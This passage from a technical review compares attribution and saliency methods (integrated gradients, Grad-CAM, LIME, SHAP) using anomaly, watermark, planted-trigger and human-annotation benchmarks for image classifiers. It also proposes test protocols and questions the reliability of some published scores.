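The last column shows a method that does respond to the gap. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, proposed it after pointing out that LIME treats the model as always right. Likelihood compensation looks for the smallest correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would have made the observed value normal. For a single observation, it minimises

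$$\frac{\bigl(y - f(x+\delta)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term is the gap that remains after the correction, measured against the model's usual error $\sigma$. The other two terms keep the correction small, and the last one also tends to concentrate it on a few inputs. With $\nu = 0$ and a very small $\lambda$, an observed value of 12 gives a correction of (+2, +1), because the model would have predicted 12 from readings of 5 and 2.

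Idé and Abe compared six methods on a wavy function of two inputs, at a point where the prediction was 0. The observed value was +1 in one case and −1 in the other. Only likelihood compensation gave different scores for the two cases.

In a linear model like the one above, the correction is always proportional to the slopes, so it shows the direction and size of the gap but can't identify a broken sensor. The correction also depends on the penalty, and the absolute-value penalty alone puts all of it on the first input, as (+2.5, 0). For photographs, a small correction spread over thousands of pixels could be an invisible change that fools the network rather than a meaningful repair.

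The proof covers only $f(x) - y$. If we explain the squared deviation instead, $y$ does affect the map, but the baseline causes a new problem. When the observed value is 7, exactly as predicted, integrated gradients gives −42 and −7. The baseline (0, 0) has a squared deviation of 49, and the attributions add up to the fall from 49 to 0. A sensible map of an anomaly score therefore needs a normal baseline.

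### Attributing an anomaly score

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, use a detector that scores each observation from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal). To choose a baseline, they collect the training examples with the highest scores, group them so that each way of operating the machine has some examples, and take the one nearest to the anomaly. Integrated gradients then divides the difference between the baseline's score and the anomaly's among the readings.

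The test used 448 observations from an aircraft with a failing fuel pump and 406 from a ventilation unit with a faulty temperature sensor. Technicians chose the relevant readings for each fault and gave them equal shares that add up to 1. The error is the average absolute difference, per reading, between the technicians' shares and the explanation's. The last row of the table isn't from the paper. It follows from the definition of the error, because the technicians' shares add up to 1 and each observation has 16 readings in the aircraft data and 12 in the ventilation data.

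| Explanation | Aircraft | Ventilation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Zero for every reading | 6.25% | 8.3% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error of the three methods on both machines, but it barely beat an all-zero explanation, and SHAP and LIME did worse than that. This casts doubt on the error measure as much as on the methods, because nobody could diagnose a fault from an all-zero explanation. Sipple and Youssef also gave integrated gradients a carefully chosen normal baseline, so its lead may come from the baseline rather than the method.

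Idé and Abe studied regression models with at most 13 inputs, and Sipple and Youssef used sensor readings, so none of this evidence comes from photographs. The same procedure could explain an image anomaly detector, but the nearest normal photograph would differ from the abnormal one almost everywhere, so credit would spread over the background. A reconstruction of the same object without its defect might be a better baseline.

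### Maps of wrong diagnoses

For a classifier, the true label corresponds to the observed value. If a network predicts a lung nodule from an image, the map of its nodule score for that image is the same whether or not the patient has a nodule. The map can therefore help to catch a mistake only if wrong predictions tend to rest on evidence that looks different from the evidence behind correct ones.

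Chapagai and colleagues tested this at all three sites, where between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were wrong. They calculated each map's enrichment, which is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. An evenly spread map has an enrichment of 1. They then estimated the chance that a correct report would have a higher enrichment than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that the measure is useless. For comparison, they did the same with the network's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

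| Measure | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment of Grad-CAM maps | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment of LIME maps | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

The LIME results come from at most 500 X-rays per site. Enrichment of SHAP maps scored 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi. The margin was better throughout, and adding Grad-CAM's enrichment to a confidence-based error detector fitted at NIH improved it by at most about 0.01 at any site. In Hanoi it made DenseNet-121's detector worse. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so the relationship the detector had learned was reversed there. Much of this reversal probably reflects which findings the network reported at each hospital.

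The structure of DenseNet-121 helps explain the failure. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the sum of its map is proportional to the logit minus a constant. A confident false alarm therefore has strong evidence somewhere on its map, and for a chest X-ray that is usually inside the chest. Enrichment can't distinguish the right part of a lung from the wrong part, because almost everything the radiologists outlined also lies inside the chest region. A finer measure might do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

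### Watermarks that the network uses or ignores

In a well-known 2019 example, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier of horses and cars using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the model layer by layer. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class, the map seemed to show that the classifier had learned a shortcut. But a method that highlights any conspicuous pattern would also have highlighted the watermark.

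In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the informative version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In the uninformative version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random initializations.

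The networks' performance confirms that the training mattered. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that the network ranks a random dog above a random cat:

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

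Networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it and did much worse once it stopped predicting the class. Networks trained with the uninformative one performed almost equally well in all three tests.

If the maps reflected this difference, the watermark should score higher in the maps of the networks that relied on it. For every test photograph, with and without the watermark, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute pixel score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever version the network had trained on.

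They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

| Method | Watermark present or not | Informative or uninformative in training | Uninformative in training or never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP (ε version) | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP (αβ version) | 54% | 3% | 17% |

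Deconvolution is an older method that also works backwards through the network. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation for an edge filter, which doesn't use the network.

For comparison, an ideal map might give a ratio of 2 when the watermark is present and the network relies on it, and 1 in the other three combinations of presence and reliance. If all four combinations are equally common and nothing else varies, presence and reliance each explain a third of the variation. In the study, when only informative and uninformative training were included, presence explained 61–70% of the variation and training explained 2–3%. Random differences between photographs would lower both percentages, but they can't explain why presence accounted for so much more of the variation than training.

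Novelty had a larger effect. The explanations gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained without them, and the difference between these networks and those trained with uninformative watermarks on both classes explained 10% to 33% of the variation. This importance may be partly faithful, because adding watermarks to half of the test photographs lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without them from 0.898 to 0.871, so the unfamiliar pattern affected their scores. The other networks had presumably learned to discount it.

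The watermark's fixed position also complicates the test, because a network can treat an empty corner as evidence. With the 80% and 20% split, a watermark makes "dog" four times as likely as "cat", and a missing watermark reverses those odds. But the empty corner received only average credit in the maps of photographs without a watermark. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with watermarks in varying positions, which makes an empty corner weaker evidence, and got equivalent results.

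### Brightness, and what the maps may still contain

The watermark brightened the pixels it covered and added sharp edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs with the colour encoding inverted, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. Inversion preserves the information in the photographs, and the networks performed about equally well with either encoding.

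The maps changed considerably. Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks but showed no clear change for the others. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still assigned more importance to the watermark, which suggests that they respond mainly to its edges.

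For integrated gradients, the likely reason is the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which also gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, the baseline is zero, and the average gradient stays the same. The pixel's score rises by 75%. With inverted encoding, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.3, so its score halves. A white baseline has exactly the same effect on integrated gradients as inverting the encoding with a baseline of zero, so this check does not require retraining a network.

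In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. They split 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation. For one set of networks, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. These networks relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet every method except deconvolution gave lightness a larger share of the credit in bright images and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not brightness had been informative in training. Deconvolution came closer to the desired behaviour. It gave lightness slightly more credit in both dark and bright altered images, but only for networks that had learned to use brightness.

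Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features, rather than what the network learned, drive these maps. The evidence supports this well for maps of absolute values, but signed maps may contain more information. Suppose two watermark pixels score +0.3 and +0.1 in a network that relies on the watermark, and +0.2 and −0.2 in one that ignores it. The absolute values add up to 0.4 for both networks, but the signed totals are 0.4 and 0. Because integrated gradients is complete, its signed total for a region is a better guide to that region's contribution than the brightness of the map.

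The study also didn't test LIME, Kernel SHAP or Grad-CAM. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only changes in the score, so a watermark with no effect on the score should get little credit, unless the fill that replaces it changes the score itself. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel values, but its channels may still respond to the watermark's edges. These predictions still need to be tested. The results for Gradient SHAP are weak evidence about the other algorithms called SHAP.

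### Planted triggers

Another way to get a known answer is to train a network to react to a specific trigger. The tester adds a sticker to a small share of the training images and relabels them, so the network learns to associate the sticker with the new label. Security researchers call this a backdoor or trojan. The 2024 backdoor benchmark that compared maps of logits and probabilities used the same idea.

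In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet: four stickers, four visual styles applied to the whole image, and four ordinary objects such as forks. The network classified 95.8% of test images with a smiley sticker as "bullfrog", but only 30.8% of those that happened to contain a fork as "cicada".

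Casper and colleagues then used 16 attribution methods to make maps for images that contained a sticker, and measured the correlation between each map and the sticker's outline. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, even though the conditions were favourable because the tester already had images with the trigger. They point out that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

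A trigger has an advantage over a lesion or a watermark because little else in the image supports the target class. Almost nothing in a photograph of a wallet supports "bullfrog", so the smiley accounts for nearly the whole score. When a photograph of a dog has a watermark, the dog's recognisable face can support the same class, which makes it less clear which feature produced the score.

The sticker's outline isn't always the correct explanation, though. Two of the stickers worked only on one class of image. A strawberry on a red wolf made the network predict "goose", but the training data also included correctly labelled images of other classes with strawberries on them. If the "goose" score is high only when both the wolf and the strawberry are present, each has a Shapley value of half the score. A test that counts only the strawberry as correct would penalise an accurate Shapley map.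 The network may also need only part of a sticker, such as the eyes of the smiley.

Stickers are also conspicuous, so a map may score high only because it highlights conspicuous things. To rule this out, the tester has to show the same sticker to a network that ignores it.

### A protocol that crosses presence with reliance

The design below varies two things separately: whether the anomaly is in the image and whether the network relies on it. In this constructed example, each number is the credit that a map gives to the sticker's area:

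| Map | Relied on, present | Relied on, absent | Ignored, present | Ignored, absent | Difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Edge filter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Partly faithful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column is the effect of adding the sticker when the network relies on it, minus the effect when the network ignores it. For the partly faithful map, that is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Testing only the network that relies on the sticker would make the edge filter look useful.

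1. Choose a sticker of 64 by 64 pixels for photographs of 224 by 224. This is about two cells wide on a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid. Put it in a random position away from the main object, so that it covers little other evidence and an empty corner doesn't become a clue.
2. Prepare a bright, a dark and a low-contrast version of the sticker, and use them equally often in training. If a map marks only the bright one, it is probably responding to brightness.
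3. Train networks on two classes with the sticker on 80% of one class and 20% of the other, on 50% of both, and on neither. Use five random seeds for each, which makes 15 networks.
4. Take 200 test photographs and make four copies of each, one without a sticker and one with each version. Explain the logit of the class that the sticker favoured in the informative training data, even when the network predicts the other class.
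5. Measure reliance directly by recording how much that logit changes when the sticker is added. Subtract the average change from pasting a piece of another photograph's background in the same place, because any pasted patch can disturb a network. If a network that should ignore the sticker reacts to it, treat the sticker as used.
6. Make the maps, and add up the signed scores in the sticker's area. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, make that area a region of its own in all four copies. To include Grad-CAM, also compare the area's share of the positive credit, since Grad-CAM's values have no fixed scale.
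7. Calculate the difference between the two effects for each method, with a 95% interval from resampling the photographs. Check across photographs whether the sticker's credit rises with the change in the logit. Run an edge filter and the raw image through the same steps.
8. Report the networks that never saw the sticker separately, because novelty can raise both the sticker's credit and its real effect. Repeat integrated gradients with a white baseline.

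With 1,000 trials per map, LIME and Kernel SHAP need 24 million passes, which take just under seven hours at 1,000 images a second. Testing only Grad-CAM and integrated gradients takes a small fraction of that time.

Real lesions need a different version of the test, because the tester can't decide which ones the classifier relies on. Before looking at any maps, the tester can use the mammography audit's method of filling in the lesion to sort lesions into those the classifier uses and those it doesn't. Maps that reflect what the classifier relies on should mark the used lesions more often than the unused ones. The hit rate for the unused lesions shows how often the maps mark a lesion merely because it stands out.

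## Measuring semantic alignment

Of the three usual scores for semantic alignment, one uses the map's highest point, one uses the distribution of its values, and one uses the area above a cut-off.

### Three scores and what they reward

The pointing game measures the share of images in which the highest-scored pixel falls inside the region people marked. It is the same metric as the hit rate in the chest X-ray study.

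The energy-based pointing game is the same measure as CLEVR-XAI's mass accuracy, the share of the map's values $s_i$ that falls inside the marked region $O$. Intersection over union (IoU) first applies a cut-off to get a set of marked pixels $B$, then divides the area that $B$ and $O$ share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} s_i}{\sum_i s_i} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap O|}{|B \cup O|}$$

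Suppose an image has 100 equal cells and the object fills 20 of them. Cells that the table doesn't mention score 0.

| Map | Pointing game | Energy | IoU, cut-off 0.5 | IoU, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: 2 object cells at 1.0 | hit | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spill: 20 object cells at 1.0, 20 background cells at 0.6 | hit | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Stray peak: 20 object cells at 0.8, 1 background cell at 1.0 | miss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

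The pointing game uses only the peak of each map, so the third map scores zero because of one wrong cell. The energy score depends on how much of the map's total falls inside the object, so the first map gets the maximum score even though it misses 18 of the object's 20 cells. IoU is higher when the marked area matches the object's size and shape, but which map scores highest depends on the cut-off.

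All three scores also depend on the size of the object. Here the object fills 20% of the image, so a random point hits it 20% of the time, a flat map has 0.20 of its energy on the object, and marking the whole image gives an IoU of 0.20. If the object filled 60% of the image, all three figures would be 0.60. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the result of a control map on the same images.

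### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison. They used 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet-S and explained the predicted class. Their 13 methods were:

- plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP
- input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image
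- Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++
- LIME, RISE and occlusion
- attention rollout and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, both on ViT-B/16 only

The comparison did not include Kernel SHAP. The pointing game counted a hit anywhere inside the smallest upright box around each object's outline. A random point scored 0.61.

| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
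| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| PVT-v2 (attention over a reduced grid) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| MaxViT-S (local and global attention) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| MobileViT-v2 (convolutions and attention) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
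| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

LIME is the most consistent of the four methods and never scores below 0.80. Integrated gradients scores barely better than a random point on four of the transformers. The test may be more responsible for this than the method, because a single noisy pixel can decide the result. Blurring the maps first, as Rao and colleagues did, would probably raise the score.

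A score near 1 is easy to get on this benchmark because the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average and usually include its centre. Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92. A map that always peaks in the middle would probably do well too, but the benchmark's only control was a random point.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured energy inside the exact outlines, which cover 18% of the picture on average. The typical object would fill less than a third of its box, compared with 79% for a circle. Photographs with several separate objects could explain part of this gap, since one box has to enclose them all.

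| Network | Grad-CAM | VarGrad | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

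A flat map would score 0.18, and no method exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM had perfect scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but only 51% to 60% of its energy fell on the object. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. This part of the benchmark doesn't include integrated gradients, LIME or Gradient SHAP, so it can't be used to rank the four main methods by how well they match an object's exact outline.

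Low resolution probably limits Grad-CAM's energy score. A square object 96 pixels wide covers 18% of a 224-by-224 image. If it sits half a cell off a 7-by-7 grid in both directions, it touches 16 cells but has the area of only 9. A map that marks those 16 cells equally, and no others, puts 9/16 of its energy, or 0.56, on the object, even though every marked cell contains part of the object. Grad-CAM's result on ResNet-50 is close to that.

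Some of VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad may come from the scale of its values and not from finding the object more reliably. VarGrad's values are variances, which are in squared units, and squaring concentrates a map on its peaks.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on linear attention

Nishankar and colleagues attribute EfficientViT-B2's drop to 0.55 to linear attention, which gives every cell access to the whole image and so makes the cells more alike. The drop isn't due to a missing or coarser grid, because EfficientViT-B2 and Swin-B both end with a 7-by-7 grid.

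On 20 images, the variation in feature strength across the grid, divided by the average strength, was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. The Grad-CAM maps still had a sharp peak, but it was often in a corner or on the background.

Global access can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also lets every patch exchange information with every other, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. The problem does seem to be with Grad-CAM, since LIME scores 0.90 and occlusion 0.88 on the same EfficientViT-B2. If hiding the object changes the network's output most, the network depends on the object, and a map that highlights other regions misses that evidence.

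### How far the rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network, then calculated the rank correlation for each pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. They conclude that results from convolutional networks transfer only weakly to transformers.

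Much of this comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which rank near the top on some networks and at the bottom on others. Recalculating from the published scores without those two raises the average correlation to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 to 0.87. So the ranking of the other nine methods transfers fairly well across networks, but Grad-CAM needs to be checked again on every new architecture.

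The published scores also warrant some caution. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. Scores computed on 50 images are always multiples of 0.02, but with 1,000 images this pattern would be an extraordinary coincidence. If these scores do come from 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

Gradient SHAP's results for the seven transformers may have come from a different process than the other methods' results. The benchmark reports Gradient SHAP's sensitivity and sparseness (how concentrated the map is) for these models to three decimals, and all 14 values end in zero. The other methods' values don't show this pattern.

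Across the eight networks, only plain gradients and input × gradient differed significantly from SmoothGrad, the best-ranked method. This result does not support a fine-grained ranking of LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP.

The benchmark can't show whether the better-aligned maps were also more faithful. For its main faithfulness score, it hides 20 random sets of 224 features in each image and correlates each set's total attribution with the change in the model's output. Average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it probably hardly changed the output.

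### Saliency-Bench

ImageNet-S covers everyday objects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets from different fields and tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, input × gradient, occlusion and RISE on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They left out LIME and SHAP. The table gives mean IoU first and the pointing game second, for ResNet-18:

| Images and task | Number | Marked region | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
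|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, man or woman | 5,000 | annotators' choice | 0.130 / 0.308 | 0.344 / 0.214 |
| Scenes, natural or urban | 5,000 | annotators' choice | 0.366 / 0.478 | 0.536 / 0.281 |
| Chest CT, lung nodule or none | 5,250 | radiologists' consensus | 0.097 / 0.235 | 0.125 / 0.171 |
| Pancreas CT, tumour or none | 361 | expert outline | 0.062 / 0.211 | 0.091 / 0.139 |
| Luggage X-rays, banned item or none | 17,654 | inspectors' box | 0.124 / 0.698 | 0.142 / 0.623 |
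| Pets, 37 breeds | 7,390 | foreground | 0.156 / 0.322 | 0.175 / 0.247 |
| Actions, 127 classes | 11,511 | foreground | 0.401 / 0.398 | 0.421 / 0.307 |
| Objects, 20 classes | 4,318 | foreground | 0.496 / 0.216 | 0.515 / 0.330 |

Integrated gradients has a higher IoU than Grad-CAM on all eight datasets, but Grad-CAM does better in the pointing game on seven. With VGG-19, integrated gradients again has the higher IoU on all eight, and Grad-CAM does better in the pointing game on six. Either method could therefore appear better aligned if a paper reported only one of these scores. RISE has the highest IoU of all six methods in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model.

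In Zhang and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU of the six methods on both medical datasets with both networks, although they write that it tends to do better on those datasets. The pancreas results are weak evidence because only 15% of the 361 images, about 54, were used for testing.

On the 20-class object dataset, Grad-CAM's mean IoU of 0.496 is hard to reconcile with its highest pixel landing on the object in only 21.6% of images. The share of marked pixels that lie on the object is at least as large as the IoU, because the union of the marked area and the object can't be smaller than the marked area. A pixel drawn at random from the marked area would therefore hit the object at least 49.6% of the time, and the highest pixel is always in that area. The same pattern appears for all six methods on both networks. Either the highest pixels systematically fall outside the object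 or, as seems more likely, one of the two scores contains an error.

### Parts and fine-grained classes

An object's outline is a crude standard when the classes look alike. Two species of sparrow have nearly the same outline and may differ mainly in a stripe above the eye. A map that highlights the whole bird and one that highlights just the stripe both stay inside the outline, but only the second shows how to tell the species apart.

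Some researchers have asked people to mark the parts of an image that matter. For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), non-expert volunteers marked relevant regions in 100 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers combined the markings into weighted masks. In *Towards a Reliable Evaluation of Local Interpretation Methods* (2021), 40 people each chose 4 to 8 of the roughly 100 superpixels in an image. If 36 of them chose an elephant's trunk, it got a weight of 0.9.

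The 2021 study scored maps by their average absolute difference from these weights, which favors maps that are mostly blank. If the superpixels are about equal in size, the weights average between 0.04 and 0.08 over the image, which is also the error of a blank map. A map with an average value of 0.2 has an error of at least 0.12, even if its peaks are exactly where people put theirs.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, worked with CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species in which annotators marked 15 points such as the beak and wings. They used three scores:

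- The background fraction is the share of the map's total outside the bird, which is 1 minus the energy score.
- The keypoint emphasis ratio divides the average value near the marked points by the average over the rest of the bird. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5.
- Earth mover's distance measures how far the map's values would have to move to match a blurred map of the marked points, so a near miss costs less than a distant one.

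They trained one copy of ViT-B/16 to classify the birds and another to help write captions for them, then trained both to classify species. The two ended up about equally accurate, at 85.7% and 84.7%. With maps that combine attention and gradients, they got these results:

| Score | Classification first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Background fraction (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Keypoint emphasis ratio (higher is better) | 1.13 | 1.22 |
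| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.144 |
| Average confidence, most important patches removed first | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Average confidence, least important patches removed first | 0.772 | 0.705 |

The differences in alignment are consistent but modest. Even in the better case, 61% of the map lies outside the bird, and the marked parts get only 22% more than the rest of the bird.

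Kibria and Lafond take the faster fall in the fourth row as a sign that the caption-trained network depends more on the marked patches. But its confidence also fell faster when the least important patches were removed first, so it may be more sensitive to missing patches in general. Removing patches in random order would help to separate the two explanations. The study also compares networks, not attribution methods, and did not use SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. Its part-level scores would work for these methods, although a Grad-CAM cell 32 pixels wide is too coarse for most beaks.

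### When a good map should miss the object

All these scores are lower for a faithful map when the classifier relies on the background, as with the hillside labelled "herd of sheep". If one classifier gets 90% of its "cow" score from the cow and another gets 90% from the meadow, a faithful map will score lower for the second classifier.

| Map | Energy on the cow, first classifier | Energy on the cow, second classifier | Average | Difference |
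|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always marks the animal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average alignment score prefers the second map, which is useless for finding out that one of the classifiers has learned to recognise meadows.

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses human-marked regions for training but also cautions that overlap with them doesn't establish what the model relies on. It treats the regions as weak and possibly incomplete guidance. Its training method finds the regions that best support the prediction and adds a penalty when the top-ranked region lies outside the marked area. A second penalty applies when lower-ranked regions outside the marked area add support for the prediction.

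This kind of training also complicates alignment tests, because a network can learn to produce better-aligned maps without changing the evidence it uses. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked their classifiers with RISE and gradient-based maps, which were not used in training. Alignment improved in most of those combinations too. This makes a real change in the evidence more plausible, although these checks still measure the maps rather than the evidence itself.

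A map that stays on the object may also hide how the network handles the background. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed images from the channels of four convolutional networks. Channels that support a class and channels that oppose it both retained background content, but their sum concentrated on the foreground. If that is right, the background largely cancels out when the channels are combined, and an unusual background might upset the balance. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the reconstructions depend on an additional trained step, so this explanation is better treated as a possibility than as a finding.

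The objection is much weaker when the tester controls which part of the image is informative, as with CLEVR-XAI's questions about a single object or a planted sticker. In those tests, a map that misses the only informative region is wrong. In the cow example, the difference between the two classifiers shows which map is faithful, even though the average doesn't.

The mammography audit compared the effect of hiding a lesion with the effect of hiding other areas of the same shape. The same check works for objects in ordinary photographs if the background has room for such an area. For this check, the 500 photographs of the earlier design should come from ImageNet-S, which supplies the object outlines. A good method should put more energy on objects that the classifier needs than on those it doesn't. The check isn't conclusive, because redundant evidence in the background can keep the score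 up when the object is hidden, but it takes only a few passes for each photograph and fill.

Computing IoU on these photographs requires no arbitrary cut-off if the number of marked pixels equals the number of pixels in the object. If a share $o$ of the object is marked, the IoU is $o/(2-o)$, so covering 60% of the object gives 0.43. The central blob should be scored the same way.

Alignment also matters when the user needs recognisable parts. A birdwatcher learning to tell sparrows apart, or a radiologist who has to act on a finding, can't do much with a scatter of dots, even a faithful one. These users need a map that is both faithful and aligned.

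### Do the maps help people?

Testing whether people can use a map requires an experiment with people, and most benchmarks don't include one. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their automated scores don't measure how well people can interpret the maps.

*Towards a Reliable Evaluation of Local Interpretation Methods* included a game in which people had to name an object after seeing only part of an image, chosen using a saliency map. The paper tested Grad-CAM, RISE and a method that searches for an informative mask, and concluded that none of the three satisfied all of its criteria. The game measures whether people can recognise the object from the marked parts, not whether they understand the classifier. For a photo of an animal in a meadow, a map that marked the animal would do well even if the classifier used the meadow.

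A more direct test is to have people predict the classifier's answers. One group sees images with the classifier's answers and maps, another sees the same images and answers without maps, and both then predict the answers for new images. The maps have helped only if the first group does better. A third group, shown edge-filter maps instead, would show whether any highlighting has the same effect.

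*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that attribution maps did little to help users understand models in realistic tasks. The maps could reveal a bias in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. A classifier that recognises huskies by the snow is a simple case, because a few maps are enough to show that it relies on the snow.

Fel considers two explanations. The first is that networks use strategies unlike human ones, so people can't make sense of even a correct map. Training networks to imitate human explanations made their strategies more human-like and improved their accuracy. The second is that a map shows where the evidence is but not which feature the network used there. A bright patch on a bird's head could stand for the colour of the crown, the shape of the beak or the stripe above the eye, and these lead to different predictions about the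 next bird. Fel addresses the second problem with CRAFT, which extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters.

The four-region example shows why faithfulness scores may not be able to replace such experiments. The Shapley map gives A and B 0.4 each, and it did better than the plain gradient's map on average comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But someone who subtracts A's Shapley value to work out what happens to the score of 1.0 when a hand covers A will say 0.6. The score actually stays at 1.0 because B is still visible, and the gradient map leads to this answer because it gives A a value of 0. If the hand covers both A and B, subtracting the Shapley values gives the correct score of 0.2, while subtracting the gradient map's values gives 1.0. A study of usefulness therefore has to test people on the questions that the map's users will face.

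## Turning scores into a choice of method

The tests in the previous sections give each method a score for every criterion, network and set of images. Choosing a method means combining these scores, and different ways of combining the same scores can lead to different choices.

### How the winner depends on the arithmetic

Kowsar and colleagues scored 11 methods on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Besides insertion, deletion, infidelity and sensitivity, they used two metrics that start from a blurred image and restore regions in order of attribution. PIC measures the network's confidence as a share of its original confidence, and AIC measures whether the network classifies the partly restored image correctly.

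The table gives the ranks of five methods, from 1 (best) to 11. The individual ranks and the medians follow from the published scores.

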